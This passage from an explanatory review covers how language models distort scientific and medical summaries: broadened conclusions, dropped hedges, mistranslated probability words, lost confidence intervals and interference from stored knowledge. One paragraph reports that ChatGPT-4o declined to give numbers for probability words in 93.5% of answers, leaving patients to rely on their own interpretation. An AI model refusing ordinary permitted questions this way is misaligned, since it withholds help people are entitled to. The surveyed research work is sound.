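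The 4.85 is also an average over an uneven mix of models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which stayed closest to the abstracts, was not in this comparison. The experts also do not represent all human writers. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that they were specialists writing for other specialists, and that a university press office may have more reason to exaggerate.

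### Prompts, temperature and newer models

Most models generalized more often when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Overall, this instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, but LLaMA 3.3's rose only from 69% to 73%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Asking models to work step by step had no significant effect overall. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording of each instruction, so the result may not apply to requests that specify what the summary should keep, such as the dose or the group.

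Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. The paper again describes this as "76% less likely", but if half of the summaries at 0.7 contained one, about 19% would at 0, a fall of 61%. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature, so lowering it is mainly an option for people who use a model through its programming interface.

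Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The clearest support is LLaMA, whose rate rose from 31% in version 2 to 69% in version 3.3 with the same access method, temperature and prompt. Claude's rate also rose, from −1% to 11% and then 20%, although none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. The GPT models don't show a steady trend, since ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee tested most of the newer models through chat websites with undisclosed temperatures, so some of the differences between generations may come from the settings.

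### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Journals keep abstracts short and cautious, but researchers often go much further in the discussion section, where they explain what the results might mean outside the study. Readers expect a summary to do some of this too, so one that goes beyond the abstract's wording may be serving its purpose. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the text, but it can't show whether they are exaggerating or drawing reasonable inferences.

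Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that broad claims are sometimes warranted and can make science easier to follow, and they did not assess whether the claims in their sample were justified. They count the broadening as an error because the user asked for a summary of a particular text. The original researchers may have left out a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and a reader of the summary can't tell whether the claim came from them or from the model. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalization can seem harmless or helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

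The objection is convincing for some cases. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would decide anything differently because of the change in tense. The objection is weaker for the dulaglutide summary, because a doctor could reasonably take it to cover other doses and years of treatment. The expert summaries also weaken the claim that summarizing requires broadening, although Grawitch replies that a digest for doctors is an unusually cautious kind of summary. A model can still interpret a study for its readers if it makes clear which conclusions are the researchers' and which it has added.

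### How people and models read generics

Whether a change of wording matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate how broadly 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion was presented as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense claim, or a claim softened with "might" or "the study suggests".

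Across all groups, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics. A change of tense therefore does affect how far a result seems to reach, though not by much. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generics as narrower than laypeople did, and both models rated them as broader:

| Group | Breadth of generics, compared with laypeople | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople |
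|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand. Using the past tense only partly fixes this, because laypeople also read past-tense claims more broadly than the two groups of specialists did.

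Peters and colleagues then asked which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers and DeepSeek in 4%. So not all models prefer the generic, and a model's stated preference may differ from what it writes in a summary. The raters also saw each conclusion without the rest of the paper, and some of the models' high ratings may reflect knowledge that the finding was well established.

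Abassy and colleagues examined why models accept some generics and reject others. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", though very few mosquitoes do, and reject "Lions are male", though about half of lions are. An earlier study had explained such judgments with two ratings. Prevalence (*P*, from 0 to 100) is how common the property is in the category. Cue validity (*C*, from −3 to 3) is how strongly the property points to that category and not to similar ones. For generics that describe a feature, people's acceptance (*A*, also from −3 to 3) roughly followed

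$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

Suppose people rate carrying malaria at 5 for prevalence among mosquitoes and 2.5 for cue validity, because an insect that carries malaria is almost certainly a mosquito. The formula gives about 1.2, so they accept the sentence about mosquitoes. If they rate being male at 50 for prevalence among lions but −2.5 for cue validity, the formula gives about −1.5, and they reject the sentence about lions.

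The two ratings affected twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, in the same direction as people, though less clearly. In almost every model, the strongest factor was whether the model judged the statement to be true. In six smaller models, Abassy and colleagues also shifted the internal values linked to that judgment, and acceptance changed accordingly.

These were everyday statements with no source attached, so the study doesn't show how models choose words for a summary. If they apply the same standard to summaries, they are using the wrong one. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" may be true and still be an unfaithful summary of a trial that tested one statin in one group of patients. The formula also shows that a reader can't tell from the form of a generic sentence whether it covers 5% of a category or 95%.

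### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear, though Grawitch notes that a trial on one article is only anecdotal.

The closest large study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examined research reports that draw on many sources. It looked for conclusions that had some support in the cited documents but were stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One model gathered evidence for each conclusion, and another gathered evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring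 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These shares may be too high. When a person rescored a sample of 73 conclusions, only 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or higher got 3 or higher again. The shares also can't be compared with the 2025 rates, because the judge assessed the strength of each conclusion, not its grammar. One familiar kind of overstatement, which Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion, turns a result from one experimental setting into a general rule. For example, one report claimed that a type of image-recognition model needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, when the evidence showed these advantages only in particular comparisons.

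Instructions worked better in Singha Roy and colleagues' study than in the 2025 study. Telling two models to match their claims to the evidence lowered the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more from 29% to 26% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models were also given the full text of the documents they had cited, the share fell to 12% and 25%. One likely reason the full text helped is that the models had seldom read their sources in full. Luna had opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 2%, so they had often not seen limits stated deep in a paper.

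## Do models preserve hedges and stated probabilities?

A summary can keep a study's numbers, group and limits but still make its conclusion sound more certain by changing or dropping hedges, words or phrases such as "may" and "suggests" that lower the certainty of a claim. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "appears to be" to "is" in a sentence about what influences antibiotic prescribing. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) report this case in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a detailed study of what they call certainty distortion, a change in how confident a claim sounds after a model rewrites it.

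### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source *x*ₒ and a model's rewrite *x*ₘ, the change is

$$\delta = c(x_m) - c(x_o)$$

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. If 30 of 100 rewrites are more certain than their sources, 20 are less certain and 50 are unchanged, the rate is 50%. Increases in certainty then outnumber decreases by 1.5 to 1.

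Nobody can observe *c* directly. Belem and colleagues tried earlier software that scores each text separately, but it rarely detected when a sentence became more certain. So they had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts side by side without knowing which was the source. The judge chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It compared each pair once in each order, and the researchers counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers chose different texts.

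To validate the judge, 129 people with university degrees made the same comparisons on a sample of 240 pairs. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical person, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for an average reader. But people often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), even about whether certainty had changed at all, so certainty distortion is a less clear-cut error than a wrong number.

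The judge also produces some false positives. In an early test with a simpler scale, it flagged a change in certainty in 13 of 100 pairs designed to be equally certain. It detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases.

### How often certainty changes

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

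| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Increases per decrease (science / X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
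| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

Most of these changes are small. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the rate for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. The judge's false alarms affect the results less. If it made the same mistakes on the models' paraphrases as in the early test, the true range for scientific findings would be about 30–62% instead of 37.5–64%.

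The rates for X-ray reports are lower even though the researchers chose half of the sentences for their uncertain wording. Most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions, so the rate for a typical report would probably be even lower. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may reuse familiar phrasing from similar scientific claims in their training data, which they can't do when describing one patient's lungs.

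Most of the models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. Mostly hedged sources could explain some of this imbalance, because a hedged sentence has more room to become firmer. To check this, the researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings more certain, but the models made only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of findings that were already confident, including one in which Gemini changed "show" to "proves".

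Shortening explains only part of the bias, since a model can save words by cutting hedges. Even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models made about 45% to 55% of them more certain than the source.

### Models and journalists

The rates may be high for news because the models imitate journalism. When a source stated that studies "provide evidence" for a way of regrowing tissue, Claude and Gemini wrote that researchers or scientists "have discovered" it. GPT-5.4-nano, which had the lowest rate, kept "provide evidence".

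Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on the sentences that journalists had written about these findings. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, about half the rate for the best of the five models. The researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because the journalists had the whole story to draw on and weren't trying to restate a single sentence. The choice of sentences may also have favoured the journalists, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version other people had rated as a close match, and didn't filter the models' rewrites this way. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the models are simply reproducing the average habits of science reporters.

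### Larger models and repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. Splitting their results by direction shows that size affects the direction of the changes as well as their number:

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-rays: more certain | X-rays: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
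| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of slightly more news sentences than the nano version (46.1% against 44.3%), but it weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened far fewer claims than Claude Haiku 4.5 and weakened about as many. So not every model is biased toward certainty when rewriting news, and the bias may be shrinking in some model families. But in X-ray reports, all six models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

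Small changes can add up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, as happens when one agent summarizes another's notes. Most of the distortion in scientific findings appeared in the first rewrite and then levelled off, but distortion in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain barely changed. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the difference.

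### Whole documents and abstracts

When the five original models paraphrased or summarized whole abstracts, the judge first matched each claim in the output to one in the source. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For full X-ray findings, certainty changed in 2% to 5% of matched claims. Belem and colleagues regard these results as preliminary because they did not check the matching step against human readers.

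Even an accurate restatement of an abstract can overstate a paper's findings, because the abstract may make stronger claims than the discussion. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. The discussion had the weakest claims in six of the journals. In the humanities and social science journals, the claims were about equally strong in all three sections.

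A model that can't get past a paywall, or doesn't open the full paper, will therefore often see a more confident version of the result. Thelwall tested one model on one publisher's journals and examined no summaries, so the study identifies a risk but doesn't measure an error rate. The risk is plausible because the research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested had opened few of the documents they cited.

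### Temperature, instructions and beliefs

Belem and colleagues found that distortion was 9% to 20% higher with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, than with ordinary sampling. Most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broadened conclusions at temperature 0, which also minimizes randomness, so reducing randomness may lessen one kind of distortion while worsening another.

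Belem and colleagues don't identify the cause, but one possibility is that models usually slightly favour the confident word and greedy decoding amplifies that preference. If a model rewriting a hedged sentence gives "shows" a probability of 60% and "suggests" 40%, ordinary sampling will keep the hedge in about 40% of rewrites, and greedy decoding will never keep it.

Adding instructions to the original prompt helped more. The three instructions were to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty almost equally common. In the paraphrases, the share of claims that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that became less certain fell from 23.9%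 to 20.7%.

A general instruction can correct an average bias by making a model more cautious overall. Preserving the certainty of a particular sentence is harder, because the model has to identify how strong the original wording is and find an equally strong replacement. If its rewrites are too strong about as often as they are too weak, the average looks right even though many rewrites are wrong. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the remaining 40%. Belem and colleagues suggest checking each rewrite against its source or training models to preserve certainty.

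The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they believe and weaken the ones they doubt. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how confidently, then compared the answers with the changes it had made. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the pattern. The test relied on the models' reported beliefs, which may not match whatever guides their word choices.

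### Hedges in medical records

Losing a hedge can be especially harmful in a medical record, where "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, report much worse results than Belem and colleagues did. They used fixed rules to assign each of 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents one of five levels of certainty: definite absence ("no pneumonia"), "likely", "possible", "unclear", and conditions that a doctor only wants to check for. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B then summarized the documents for doctors and rewrote them for patients.

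Only 33% to 55% of the findings appeared in the output. Of these, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite statements. Instructing the models to preserve hedges raised the share that kept their level to 56–63% in summaries for doctors, but only to 43–48% in versions for patients. The models could often identify the hedges they failed to keep. When asked directly, Gemini chose the right level for 78% of a sample.

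These rates are probably too pessimistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 34%, on the versions for patients. Plain denials such as "no pneumonia" make up 35% of labelled findings. If denials were equally common among the findings Claude kept, and Claude preserved every denial, it must have changed every hedge. Yet in Belem and colleagues' study, the same model changed the certainty of only 20% to 29% of X-ray sentences. Longer documents may explain some of the gap, but the scoring probably also missed hedges and denials that the model reworded. Du and colleagues checked the labels on a sample of source documents by hand and found that 82% were correct, but this check did not cover the scoring of the rewrites.

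*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models' summaries for patients reflected altered wording in real reports, such as "cannot exclude" in place of "no evidence of". GPT-5, acting as judge, rated GPT-5-mini's summaries as preserving diagnostic certainty in about 85% of cases after such substitutions, and in about 90% after the researchers removed whole findings instead.

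The researchers found that GPT-5-mini missed 22.3% of the changes to confidence terms and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 19.6%. For the word "suspicious", they missed 52% and 59%, respectively. The real miss rates may be lower, because the researchers searched the judge's list of changes for the altered words and could have overlooked a change that the judge described differently.

The certainty scores are also hard to trust. Two radiologists gave yes-or-no verdicts on 105 of the summaries, and their agreement on certainty was 0.50, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Two people answering at random would also be expected to score 0.50 if they said "yes" as often as each other. GPT-5's agreement with the radiologists was 0.52 to 0.54. This is comparable to the agreement between experts, as the paper says, but the experts agreed no more than chance would predict.

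### Turning probabilities into words

A model may also have to replace a number with a phrase, such as "unlikely" for 15%. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. The researchers simulated a forecasting system that produces 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The models chose one phrase from a list of seven to describe how likely the event was, and one from another list of seven to describe how uncertain the forecast was.

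The score measures how often the stronger phrase went to the higher value when forecasts received different phrases. It also penalizes models for phrases they never used. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the probabilities that experts attach to them. Most of the other models, many of them small, did much worse and tended to overstate likelihood.

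On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how widely the estimates varied. Giving them the most likely value and a measure of the forecast's precision did not help, so they probably had trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The low scores are partly due to the test's design. For an event with a probability near 50%, the least precise forecasts had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the most precise about 1.6. A careful writer would not call either "completely uncertain", but models lost points for not using that phrase. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the forecasts, a more direct measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. A reader who sees "somewhat certain" in both cases still can't tell whether the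 likely range is about 36% to 64% or 47% to 53%.

### Turning words back into probabilities

The reverse step can introduce a larger error, because official definitions of probability words can differ greatly from everyday usage. Under European guidance on drug labels, a "common" side effect is one that affects 1% to 10% of patients. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since succeeded, what percentage such words meant:

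| Word | European guidance | People's average reading | Range of the four models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 1.6–6% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 9.5–15% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Possible | None | 43.3% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Likely | None | 71.9% | 66.8–74.2% |

The models agreed closely on "likely" but not on "common" or "possible". ChatGPT-4o put "common" at 38.5% on average, which is nearly eight times too high if a leaflet uses the word for a side effect that affects 5% of patients. Jackson and colleagues had to require the models to give a number, because otherwise ChatGPT-4o declined in 93.5% of its answers and Claude in 31%. Declining avoids a wrong figure but leaves patients to rely on their own interpretation, which is often less accurate than the models'.

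How models interpret a probability word also depends on the statement it is attached to. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, a 2024 study, used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". It asked 94 people how likely Sonia thought rain was, regardless of their own views. According to a review of earlier work in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models interpret such words much as people do, but their own beliefs about the statement distort their interpretation far more than people's beliefs do. A model's beliefs may therefore affect its output more when it converts someone else's hedge to a number than when it rewords the hedge.

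### Confidence intervals and margins of error

Confidence intervals and margins of error express uncertainty numerically, so researchers who look for lost hedges can miss the removal of an interval or margin. For example, shortening the migraine trial's result to "3 fewer days" removes the interval but no hedge.

Nobody appears to have counted how often models drop these ranges. The closest evidence is in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), which had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize clinical trials in 150 to 200 words. One annotator scored a sample of 51 outputs from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on several measures. The average was 2.73 for statistical claims, including significance and confidence intervals, and 2.29 for the accuracy of numerical results. The 2.73 doesn't show how often intervals were dropped, because it also covers statements about significance, and a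 summary that lost an interval could still get a 2 if the annotator considered the omission minor.

In one example from Belem and colleagues, the source sentence reported that 4.7% of patients on one treatment had to stop because of bleeding, compared with 1.7% on another. The rewrite kept only the claim that "significantly more" patients had stopped, so a reader couldn't tell that the difference was 3 percentage points.

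In another, patients with poor health literacy averaged 37.4 on the SwQoR questionnaire, and those with adequate literacy averaged 17.7. The standard deviations were 34.7 and 21.0, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced all four numbers with "substantially superior" and kept only the p-value, which indicates how surprising the difference would be if the groups were the same, not how large it is. The model also described the scores as ratings of sleep quality, although SwQoR measures recovery after surgery.

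## Why do models distort quantities they can read?

The best models can usually read the numbers in a source. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, read about 96% of the numbers hidden in company reports. Misreading therefore can't explain most of the errors in their restatements. At least six other causes are possible, and several may operate at once. Most of the evidence for them is indirect, because few experiments have changed one cause at a time and counted the resulting errors.

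### Training examples with unsupported numbers

Older summarization models learned from documents paired with human-written summaries. Training raised the probability the model gave to each word of the human summary. If that summary contained a number missing from the document, the model could improve only by guessing. It would learn that disaster stories usually have a death toll, and roughly how large death tolls are.

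XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, contains many such pairs. Its creators removed the opening sentence from each of about 227,000 news articles and treated it as a summary of the rest. A journalist who gives the death toll in the opening sentence doesn't need to repeat it later. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) found that fewer than 16% of the test summaries had quantities that also appeared in their articles. Only about 55% of XSum summaries contain a quantity, so if the test set is typical, this is fewer than 29% of the summaries with quantities. The share whose quantities are supported by the article is probably somewhat higher, because a search for matching words can miss a date or total that a reader could work out from the text.

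Summarization systems of that period made the expected errors. One article described a new volcanic eruption and mentioned that more than a dozen people had died in an eruption in 2014. The summary reported at least 11 dead and 20 injured in the new eruption. In another article, a fraud victim had lost 5,000, but the summary said that hundreds of customers had lost more than 100,000.

Models trained on datasets other than XSum also invented numbers. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories that placed an arrest on a "Texas Highway 88" that was not in the article. Current chatbots learn from far more varied material, and their developers rarely publish it, so outsiders can't count the unsupported numbers in it. Training the same model with and without the mismatched pairs would show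 how much those pairs matter.

### How models represent numbers

White tested a different explanation, that the number is lost before the model starts writing. In the models of 2022, an encoder turned the source into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder wrote the summary from them. White gave eight encoders short inputs such as "10.3%", "15 basis points", "15.3 billion" and "27.3-65.1", then trained a small separate network called a probe to recover the values from the vectors. Other probes were trained to add two numbers or name the unit. If a probe trained only to recover the value can't do it, the decoder will probably have trouble too.

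For percentages up to 99.9, the probe's average error was 4.6 with ProphetNet (the best encoder), 9.4 with random vectors in place of an encoder's output, and 11.7 with T5 (the worst encoder). No encoder was best on every task.

The random vectors must have kept different words apart, because the probe could use them to pick the right unit out of 173 possibilities 99.5% of the time. An encoder that did worse than random vectors had made the value harder to extract than an arbitrary code would, but had not necessarily lost it. White also left open whether the encoders with the lowest scores belonged to the models that invented the most numbers.

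A model can copy a number without representing its size. *MOLDCAST* (2026) describes a model that searches for contradictory sentences and represents numbers more as separate labels than as points on a scale. It recognises the same number in different sentences and partly matches "seven" with "7", but it treats 6 as contradicting 7 as strongly as it contradicts 90. For this model, "about 1,200" is as far from 1,250 as from 9,000. A summarizer that stored numbers this way could copy them perfectly but would have no basis for telling which roundings were harmless.

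That is only a possibility, because the model in *MOLDCAST* doesn't write summaries. It would also explain just a small part of the problem. In the financial summaries that Cao and colleagues checked, all three models made fewer rounding errors than misattributions.

### Prior knowledge against the source

A model also stores facts from its training and may report these instead of what the document says. To measure this, researchers alter a fact in a document and see which version the model reports. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this mainly with numbers in *ClashEval*. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They also altered some names and places. Each model answered a question first without the document and then with it.

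The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong:

| Model (2024 versions) | Gave the document's answer | Gave its own answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
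| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |

Wu and colleagues measured factuality, so they counted the first column as errors and ranked Claude Opus highest. Judged by faithfulness, the ranking reverses and Claude Opus did worst. But the models were answering questions about the world rather than summarizing, and in that setting a chatbot arguably should refuse to repeat a tenfold overdose.

Models were less likely to accept a document's value the further it was from their own answer, and more likely to accept it when they were unsure. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 20 mg. It switched to the document's value when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

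Some answers in the "neither" column are new numbers, which would be fabrications in a summary. For example, without a document, GPT-4o said a congressman became chairman of a committee in 1975. Given a document that said 1987, it answered 1977.

Most people who ask for a summary haven't altered the source, so cases where the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong are closer to ordinary use. In those cases, the six models gave the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time and their own only 4% to 7%.

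Later studies seem to disagree about how strong the effect is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence, such as the wrong director for a film, before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. The rate fell to about 85% for Claude and GPT-5.5 when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026), two open models received wrong information on questions they could answer unaided, and they answered correctly only 8% and 12% of the time.

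In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found much more interference. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage provided. It was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than when the two agreed. Some passages were absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. But contradictions made almost no difference when the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence.

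How much work a model must do to get from the source to the answer may explain much of this disagreement. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered entries in a football database, including national capitals and players' heights and birth dates, and told models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall when the answer was in a single cell. It fell 10 points when the model had to connect tables, and 19 points when it also had to select, order or compare records. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy fell less, from 94.6% to 89.2% on the hardest questions. The 19-point drop represents only 14 of 74 questions, and not all of those involved quantities. But when Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for changed answers, many cited real-world facts that the tables contradicted.

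So a current model will usually copy a surprising number correctly, and its stored knowledge is more likely to interfere when it has to combine several facts. Nobody has found a single faulty part of the models that explains this interference. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in small open models. With two of Gemma-2b's heads off, the model became more likely to repeat a false fact when the text had been changed by only one word, but less likely when a whole paragraph supported the false fact. The same head can evidently push the model towards its memory in one context and towards the document in another.

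A model has no memorized result for a newly published trial that could compete with the one in the text, so this cause should be weakest for the figures that people most need a summary to get right. The model may still default to what is common. Claude Opus 4.6's replacement of Krippendorff's alpha with the more common Cohen's kappa is consistent with this, but a single case is weak evidence.

### Exaggeration by human writers

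Models learn to write from human text, and people strengthen scientific claims too. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They rated causal claims on a scale from "associated with" through "might increase" to "increases". Of the press releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger claim than the paper.

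Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. When the press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. In a replication using press releases from 2014 and 2015, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) found 82% and 16%. Whether the exaggeration starts with the press release or the journalist, the effect on a model's training data is similar, since the firm version of a finding appears there more often than the paper alone would suggest.

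*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 findings from papers with news stories or tweets that reported them. The report was more certain than the paper in 33.0% of pairs, more general in 42.5% and more specific in 28.5%. In one pair, a correlation involving fathers and adolescents became a claim about parents and kids that something "could" cause eating disorders, so the report was less certain than the paper but made a broader, causal claim.

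Across news and tweets together, certainty changed in 60% of the pairs, far more than the 23.9% that Belem and colleagues found for news sentences from the same collection. The gap is probably due more to how certainty was measured than to journalists. Wührl and colleagues had people rate each finding separately instead of side by side, using a four-point scale, and the raters often disagreed. The study also left out pairs with nearly identical wording. The 60% therefore doesn't show that human writers distort certainty as often as language models do.

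Belem and colleagues suggest that models may learn the habits of each kind of writing and apply them regardless of the source. Journalism tends to drop hedges, and radiology has established phrases for degrees of doubt, which would explain why news rewriting produced the most distortion and X-ray reports the least. The explanation fits plain paraphrases of scientific findings less well, because hedging is normal in academic prose. A model that imitated that prose should have kept the hedges as they were, but all five models often changed them.

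### Rewards for decisive answers

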